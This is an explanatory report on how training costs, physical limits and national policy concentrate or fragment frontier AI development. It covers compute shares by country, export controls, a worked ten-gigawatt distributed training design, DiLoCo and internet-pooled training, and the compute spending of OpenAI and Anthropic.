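# Concentration and fragmentation in frontier AI: computing costs, physical limits and national policy

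## What a frontier model takes to build, and what concentration and fragmentation mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. One example from November 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the model had scored a record 174 on an index combining many tests of ability, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

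Very few organisations can build a frontier model, and concentration and fragmentation both affect which ones can. Concentration is the narrowing of a market, an input or a capability to a few firms or countries. In AI it comes largely from the cost and physical demands of training, which favour developers who already have money, chips and electricity. Fragmentation occurs when government policy divides chips, models, rules or markets along national borders. A country can be subject to both at once.

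### How compute turns into capability

Current frontier models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next token (a fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the prediction. Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for a standard network is six operations per parameter per token, so a network with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand of them would take about two and a half weeks.

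A freshly pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably carry out tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve this. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In the early versions, people compared pairs of answers. Developers have since relied on problems that a computer can mark, such as code that must pass a test, because these allow vast numbers of attempts without human scoring. Each attempt requires running the model, so this stage also uses a great deal of compute (the computing power used to train or run models, and the chips that supply it).

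Inference means running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Pretraining costs the same however many people use the model, but the cost of inference rises with every request. It rises further when the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, or works as an agent through dozens of steps. Inference capacity depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic, so it can grow at a different rate from arithmetic capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents had grown almost twice as much as arithmetic capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

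Developers buy so much compute because of an empirical pattern. Researchers found around 2020 that a network's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, provided that data and parameters grow in step, and that broader abilities tend to improve as the error falls. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the remaining avoidable error. If one such increase costs $10 million, then at constant chip prices the next costs $100 million and the one after that $1 billion. The curve may not continue, and better algorithms shift it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from researchers with about as much data and compute as their predecessors had.

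But anyone with a copy of an algorithm, a dataset or a trained model can copy it again at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute differs in four ways that matter to governments. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, usually in one large data centre. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer because they are physical goods. Officials can count chips and their operations per second. And a small number of firms control several steps in making them. This argument, from February 2024, still explains well why policy has focused on chips. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips, find ways round the rules or build a separate supply.

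### From minerals to applications

The supply chain for a model begins with minerals. China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Next come the machines that make chips, above all the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to project circuit patterns onto silicon.

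Factories use those machines to make the chips and the memory. A modern AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which feed it data. A process called advanced packaging joins the parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that two chips can differ greatly in how much of each component they use, so a count of chips doesn't show which component is in short supply. A finished chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

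Chips need a data centre with power, cooling and a grid connection. A developer trains and runs the model in the data centre, and other firms or the developer itself build applications on the model, such as chatbots and coding tools.

Six layers are enough for a first view, but the real chain has many more parts. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements, then compares these with 117 policy documents from around the world. About a third of all references in those documents are to just four elements, one of which is public subsidy. About a third of the elements appear in none of the documents. Governments mostly write about the familiar parts of the chain, and a ministry can announce a national model without having considered who will package its chips or supply its networking equipment.

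### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score

25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 4 × 625 = 2,500.

Three firms with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent score

70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400.

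Squaring the shares gives the large firm most of the weight. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Both markets exceed that threshold, the second by far more. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is four for the first market and about 1.9 for the second, despite its three sellers.

The index depends on whether one counts firms or countries. If three of the four equal firms are American and one is Chinese, the index is still 2,500 by firm, but it is 75² + 25², or 6,250, by country. A government outside both countries might care much more about the country figure, since one decision in Washington could affect three of its four suppliers at the same time.

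Classifying positions in the AI supply chain by country can mean going by where companies have their headquarters or by where the activity takes place. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory. Neither kind of link shows government control.

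The models themselves show a similar pattern. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over about three years, the number with a model on what the brief calls the economic frontier, meaning the best performance available at a given price, rose from 2 to 8. A cheap model of middling ability can be on this frontier, so the number of developers at the frontier of capability alone is probably smaller than 8. A place on the economic frontier typically lasts only a few months. The field has widened by firm but hardly at all by country, since the United States and China produce the overwhelming majority of leading models.

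### Where the compute has gone

Country figures are better for compute than for the other inputs. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, is that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Earlier estimates started from known installations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, one such survey from 2025, covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that drew on Epoch AI's data said its Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Customs records partly solve this problem. Plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. Almost all of these chips must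 therefore cross a border to reach data centres outside Taiwan, which leaves a record even if the owner never announces the data centre. Epoch AI adds domestic production to these trade figures to calculate national shares of computing power.

The underlying trade data are crude. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that $143.2 billion of "computer processing units" entered the United States in the first half of 2026. Analysts have to infer from such dollar totals which chips the machines contained and how fast they run. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, regards as consistent with smuggling.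 The national shares are therefore best read as approximate. An error of a few percentage points would leave the American lead intact but would be large relative to a Chinese share of 10%.

National shares also depend on the unit. 何 puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 per cent by number but only about 10 per cent by computing power, which implies that the average chip in China has roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues put the growth in quarterly additions at about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

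An HHI by country for the period since 2022 comes to between about 5,280 and 5,610, depending on how the remaining 18 per cent divides among other countries. Ownership by firm looks quite different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the hyperscalers, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If the five held equal parts, they would contribute only about 1,010 points to an index by owner. Any inequality among them raises that number, and the smaller owners add something, but the contrast with the country figure is plain enough. (The closeness of 71 and 72 is a coincidence. One figure follows the owner, the other the place.)

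Neither figure measures use. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers rent the chips on which they train and run their models. American export controls generally permit Chinese companies to rent computing power outside China through the cloud, with some restrictions on the customer and the purpose, so the compute within China's borders understates what Chinese developers can use.

### Four kinds of fragmentation

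Governments divide the AI market in several ways, and the word "fragmentation" tends to blur them together.

Hardware supply fragments when a state stops chips, or the machines that make them, from reaching another country. States usually do this through export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or services go to a foreign country or person. Developers in the restricted country must then use weaker chips, rent chips abroad, smuggle them in, or wait for a domestic supplier.

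Governments can fragment access to models without moving any chips, by forbidding a developer to serve foreigners or by keeping a foreign model out of their own market. These restrictions work best on models that run only on their developers' servers and badly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because no one can recall the copies.

Legal duties fragment when jurisdictions impose different obligations for the same model, such as testing it, disclosing how the developer trained it, or keeping certain content out of its answers. Public investment fragments the market when each state pays for its own data centres or models. Much of this spending is called sovereign AI, a state's effort to have chips, data centres or models under its own control.

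Liu and Turobov's categories of policy instruments fit these distinctions fairly well. Restricting is the usual tool for hardware and access, requiring for legal duties, and funding for public investment. They also have a separate category, "aspire", for policies that state a goal without attaching an instrument to it. A fair number of sovereign AI announcements belong there until money or chips arrive.

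Rules can fragment across countries while the same companies keep producing the models. A European law can require an American developer to document its model, but the same company still builds it in the same data centres. A publicly funded data centre full of American chips moves computing power to a new country, but its owner still has to buy the next generation from the same seller. The effect of hardware controls is harder to judge. They may keep a rival from the frontier, which leaves fewer developers there, or they may push that rival's government to fund a second supply of hardware, which could eventually leave more.

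The OECD brief argues that countries with little AI industry of their own can still gain productivity from foreign models, but that they capture few of the profits and remain exposed to price rises, service interruptions, export controls and suppliers' decisions to reserve their best models for selected customers.

### Nine cases, 2022 to 2026

Nine cases show these forces at work. One examines the physical limits on a ten-gigawatt training run, which a developer might put on one site or spread across many. OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate the cost of staying at the frontier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the cost of following it. Two cases cover the American controls on AI chips from 2022 to 2026 and the attempt by Huawei and the Chinese state to create a second chip supply. Another covers the eighteen days in June 2026 when foreign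 use of two models was banned. To compare legal duties, one case follows a single model through the rules of the European Union, the United States and China. The remaining cases cover public investment in Europe's planned gigafactories and the United Arab Emirates' data centres, and attempts to build national models in South Korea and at the French company Mistral.

The same three questions apply to each: whether it leaves more or fewer frontier developers, whether it changes the country where they or their computers are located, and who comes to depend on whom for chips, models or licences. A single case can spread frontier AI by one measure but not by another. A new data centre in the Gulf, for example, may greatly change where compute is located, yet add no developer and leave its host more dependent on Washington than before.

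## A ten-gigawatt training run: one site or many

Developers train frontier models in a small number of very large data centres. This may be because the chips in a training run, which exchange data constantly, have to be close together. If so, only a company that could get gigawatts of electricity at a single location could stay at the frontier, and few locations can supply that much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) tests the idea by designing a ten-gigawatt training run for 23 sites.

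Epoch AI projected that training clusters would reach ten gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce, by about 2030. It designed a cluster of that size around 23 gas plants in the eastern states, spread between Illinois, New Jersey and Georgia. The plants stand idle for most of the year and have just over 10 GW of spare capacity between them. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, generates about 2 per cent of what it could and has nearly 800 MW to spare. Each plant would have a data centre next to it, and 4,800 km of fibre would join the data centres in a ring. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them as a rough guide to how much power a developer could find at sites of this size.

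### Splitting a batch between sites

A training program works through its text in batches. After each batch it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. In data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites combine these gradients into one and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. The sites only have to exchange gradients, once per batch.

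Engineers also use tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications between chips, and pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of the network on different machines. Both require many data exchanges within a batch, so Epoch AI's design keeps them inside each site, where the links are fastest.

Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 3.7 million chips. At 30 per cent of their peak speed they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known at the time. Epoch AI imagined spending this on a model with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of text. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that only some of its parameters, here 4 trillion, take part in processing any one token. The rule of six operations per parameter per token then applies to the active parameters:

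6 × (4 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A real developer would spend much of this compute on reinforcement learning and on generating synthetic text. Both are easier to split across sites, because each site can produce its own attempts or text without waiting for the others. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining because it is harder to split.

Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites. But a larger batch only makes the gradient more accurate, and beyond the "critical batch size" the extra accuracy is hardly worth the compute. Bergsma and colleagues found that this size grows with roughly the square root of the dataset, and Epoch AI extrapolated from their work to estimate it at 1.1 billion tokens. That estimate is probably the least certain number in the design. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model whose developer published unusually full details, used batches of at most 63 million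 tokens. If the critical size were half of Epoch AI's figure, the sites would have half as long for each exchange and would need links about twice as fast.

### Adding up the delay

The batch size fixes the number of updates and the time available for each:

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update.

Epoch AI rounds this to 5 seconds and allows 5 per cent of it, or 250 milliseconds, for exchanging gradients. Even if the chips did nothing useful during the exchange, a 100-day run would last only five days longer.

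To combine the gradients, each site passes partial sums to its neighbours in both directions round the ring. After one circuit every site has the total, and each link has carried about one full gradient each way. The time this takes has two main parts. Light travels through fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the delay due to distance is

4,800 km × 5 µs/km = 24 ms.

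The rest is the time needed to push the data through the link. With 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion numbers and a link of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second,

72 × 10¹² × 16 bits = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits

1.15 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.19 seconds.

The switches add less than a millisecond. The total is about 220 milliseconds, which is within the budget. Distance accounts for only about a ninth of it. Some ways of combining gradients need two circuits of the ring, which would raise the total to 240 milliseconds, still within the budget.

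Most of the time needed to exchange gradients therefore depends on bandwidth, which a developer can buy. The required 6 petabits a second is thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Sending one gradient over a 10-gigabit business internet connection would take about 32 hours. But 120 pairs of fibres are enough, with 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second on each pair. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would have enough network ports to feed its two links.

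Distance eventually limits the size of a distributed training run. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI considered a pessimistic case in which data travels twice around an 11,000 km loop for each update, taking 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could then make about 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, this caps training at roughly 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, over a thousand times the ten-gigawatt run. A single site also has a limit, because each layer of the network must wait for the one before it. Epoch AI put that limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, so moving everything to one campus wouldn't obviously allow a larger run. It expected electricity to run short first, followed by chip production.

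### What the distance costs

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre, laid underground | 4,800 km at about $60,000 per km | $290 million |
| Network switches | about 240 at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| Buildings | $11.7 million per megawatt of computing equipment | about $90 billion |
| Chips | 51,000 racks at $3 million each | about $150 billion |

Epoch AI's footnote puts the cost of buildings for 10 GW at about $90 billion. Its rounded price of $12 million per megawatt applies only to the power that reaches the computing equipment, which the footnote puts at 7.7 GW. Cooling and other overheads use the rest, so multiplying the price by the full 10 GW gives too high a figure, $120 billion. Dividing 10 GW by Epoch AI's stated overhead factor of 1.35 gives a similar result to the footnote's, with 7.4 GW for equipment and a cost of $87 billion.

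The network comes to $410 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of the buildings and less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of the buildings and chips together. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated it tenfold, it would still be below 2 per cent of that combined cost.

A developer can divide a run between 23 sites for a trivial extra sum, but the cluster itself would still cost about $240 billion, which very few companies could afford. Distributing the run therefore reduces geographic concentration without changing concentration of ownership. It also does little to hide the run from governments, because even the smallest site in the design would hold about 110,000 chips and draw 300 megawatts.

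### Why developers still want large campuses

Epoch AI expects developers to prefer one campus if they have the choice. Long links between sites are one more thing that can fail. Engineers would have to schedule work, save progress and recover from faults across 23 sites. Builders would need permits from many local authorities and skilled labour in each place, and the fibre would cross state lines.

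Building distributed sites also carries a risk, because they suit only some training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. Recent trends favour distributed sites, since reinforcement learning needs little communication. However, a new technique that relied on very fast links would put the owner of 23 separate data centres at a disadvantage.

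Electricity supply favours many sites over one. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to an American grid take more than 55 months, longer than smaller requests. Utilities hesitate to build lines and plants for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Norris and colleagues, in a 2025 estimate cited by Epoch AI, found that the existing American grid could take 76 GW of new load if data centres agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year, but this capacity is spread over many places. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by using their own generators, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

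Epoch AI forecast that developers would secure the biggest sites they could and split a training run between sites only when they had to. It expected clusters above 10 GW to be divided into sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Crusoe, an American data-centre builder, said its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW, so even a run of that size may not have to be split.

### Training across buildings today

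Large developers already train models across more than one building. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings using data parallelism, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Meta uses data parallelism between the buildings, as in the ten-gigawatt design. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic crosses between buildings, and 99 per cent of that arrives within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds for traffic inside a building.

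These distances are short, but Meta plans to spread clusters across regions more than 200 km apart. Li and colleagues say this is because grids cannot supply enough power to a single location for the synchronised clusters Meta wants next. They also found problems besides fibre delay. Meta's network loses packets of data more than twenty times as often between regions as within a building, and the chips must wait while it resends them.

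Their experiments also suggest that data parallelism may not suit a mixture-of-experts model like the one in Epoch AI's design. The sites must exchange gradients for every parameter, even though each token uses only a few of them. With 128 experts and a link that could carry a sixteenth of the traffic the chips could generate, Li and colleagues got a 49 per cent speed-up by putting different layers in different buildings instead. Data parallelism was usually better for conventional models, in which every parameter is active. Epoch AI avoids the problem by assuming a link with very high bandwidth, but a developer with less might have to divide the training differently.

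### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

Everything so far assumes an exchange after every batch. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed relaxing this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each site starts from the same model and trains its own copy for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500, on its own data. Only then does it report how far its parameters have moved. With M sites, the average change is

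Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)],

where θ is the shared starting model and θ₁ to θ_M are the copies after local training. A second optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. It also keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives better results than simply averaging the copies. The sites then start again from the new model.

With 500 local steps, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality. In the ten-gigawatt design, if the sites exchanged data every 100 batches, each exchange could take 24 seconds within the same 5 per cent budget. A link of 48 terabits a second would be enough, about a quarter of MAREA's capacity. If bandwidth were the only constraint, parts of one run could sit on different continents. No one has shown that the method works for a model close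 to this size.

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as sites join, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites Charles and colleagues, who found that going from one copy to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of an ordinary run. This extrapolates far beyond eight copies, but it suggests that a company with a few large sites would need modestly more compute with DiLoCo, and a network of thousands of small sites would need far more.

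Google's latest version, from April 2026, is designed mainly to handle hardware failures, which are already a serious problem at single sites. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues note in *Agora* (2026). At the same rate per chip, the 3.7 million chips in Epoch AI's design would have an interruption roughly every 50 seconds. If every chip had to wait for all the others, the cluster would make hardly any progress.

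*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends the result back. A group that fails drops out and catches up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight such groups spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary data parallelism, even when it could continue on the remaining chips.

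Google found that the resulting models performed about as well as the centralised baseline at every size it tested, which included conventional models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and mixtures of experts with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. In a longer run of the 5-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens and with no failures, the new method averaged 69.8 on text tests and the baseline 70.1. This looks better than the 1.5-fold penalty that Charles and colleagues found with eight copies, though an average over a few standard tests may be too coarse to reveal a loss of that size. The trillion-token run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a millionth of the ten-gigawatt run's total, and the failures were simulated on a system of thousands of real chips.

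In another Google experiment, a training run for a 2-billion-parameter model used extra chips whenever other data centres had some free, up to three times its usual number. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62 per cent of the normal time with the same total compute, while ordinary data parallelism took 80 per cent. Companies that already own data centres in many regions may benefit most, because they have plenty of idle chips to borrow.

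The fibre could also carry more than it does today. Telecoms engineers build long links to deliver almost every bit correctly and to work 99.999 per cent of the time. In November, *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) examined what DiLoCo-style training needs by simulating four sites connected over such links. On a small task, training tolerated updates with 5 bits per value instead of 16, and sites could miss 2 per cent of the rounds. At 1,000 km, the shorter format let each wavelength of light carry three times as many values. Accepting more downtime added only another 6 per cent.

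This is weak evidence for a frontier run. The model for the small task had 22,000 parameters, and the main language model had 70 million and was far from fully trained. Reddy concludes that between 1 and 5 bits per value are needed. Google had already tried 4 bits in an earlier version of DiLoCo, so part of this gain isn't new.

### Pooling chips over the internet

A more radical hope is that thousands of small owners could pool their chips over the ordinary internet and train a frontier model without any large company. This would spread out the ownership of the chips as well as their locations.

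Bandwidth is the first obstacle. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculated that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years with plain data parallelism. DiLoCo removes much of this problem. Compression reduces it further by letting participants send each value with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

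The biggest completed example is a 72-billion-parameter model from the Templar network, which belongs to the company Covenant AI. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) explains that each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only 64 values out of every 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so participants sent 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, the figure was about 82 per cent.

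Covenant AI let anyone join its training run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost roughly $330,000 at the rack price in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design. A scoring program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain coordinated the work. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 of them in an average round.

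The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet on performance. In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

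DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The company Pluralis instead divides the layers between participants, a design it calls Protocol Models. Data must then pass from one participant to the next throughout each batch, and Pluralis compresses it about a hundredfold to make this possible. The approach suits larger models better because, as a network gets wider, the computation grows with the square of the width, while the data passing between layers grows only in proportion to the width.

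Pluralis ran its largest public test in 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the system got 63 per cent as much training out of each unit of computing power as a data centre with H100s, and that the model learned nearly as well as one trained in a centralised reference run.

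Multiplying parameters by tokens by six puts these runs on one scale:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
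| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

Compute alone doesn't guarantee a good model. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU in Covenant AI's tests. Random guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four options.

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier. It compared them with Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates for newer models are informal because their developers have not published the figures. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, uses the same figure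 for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Covenant-72B used about 2,700 times less compute than that, so the gap has probably widened since Epoch AI measured it.

The runs above all fall far short of the earlier trend. Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and calculated that at those rates internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026.

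The projects that came after Covenant-72B don't change this much. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model on single chips around the world, at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. If the run continued to 2 trillion tokens, it would use 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only two and a half times as much as Covenant-72B. The next project on the part of the blockchain network where Covenant AI had trained its model was much smaller. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came out of a 70-day competition, ending in August 2026, in which participants took turns to improve a 10-billion-parameter model. Each contestant trains separately, which avoids the bandwidth problem but means that their chips aren't pooled in one run.

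Technique probably does not limit these projects. In late 2025 the Templar network sustained about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, and at that speed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 35 years. Epoch AI looked at precedents to gauge how large such a network could become. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, would have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have built equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips might support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would exceed the estimates for frontier models in early 2026, but *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028.

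The Bitcoin comparison is optimistic, because miners earn money directly from what their machines do, while a volunteer who helps train an open-weight model gets a model that everyone else can download too. Covenant AI rewards participants for useful contributions. Pluralis tries to give contributors something to sell by ensuring that no participant ever holds all the parameters, so in principle outsiders have to pay the network to use the model. Neither has yet attracted anything like $30 billion of equipment. The hyperscalers own the largest pool of suitable chips, and they can train more efficiently in their own data centres.

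Even Prime Intellect, which has done as much as anyone to develop internet training, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. Epoch AI still expects internet runs to matter for regulation, because rules that governments enforce through large data centres can't reach models trained without them. For now, models trained over the internet are about as capable as the open-weight models of 2023 or 2024.

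## OpenAI and Anthropic: the cost of staying at the frontier

No developer has yet bought a ten-gigawatt cluster, which would cost about $240 billion. But the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic now show fairly well what it costs to stay at the frontier and how much a company has to sell to afford it.

Anthropic's accounts are more detailed than OpenAI's because Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, and American law requires it to publish a prospectus first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came out on 26 October, and it added its third-quarter results a week later.

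### What the two companies spend and earn

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's dataset *Leading AI companies*. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 figure. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

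Revenue has recently grown even faster. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its spending on compute rose 382 per cent over the same period, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so it must have spent about $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its compute spending per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to just under 60 cents.

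Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The first-quarter figure is the remainder after subtracting that amount from the first-half total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The other first-quarter figures below are calculated the same way.

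| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.41 | $2.06 | about $1.70 |

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable quarter out of seven. The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the expensive compute alone would not have caused a loss. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third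 quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's adjusted margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, little of which came from running the business. Its convertible notes, debt that investors can exchange for shares, became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

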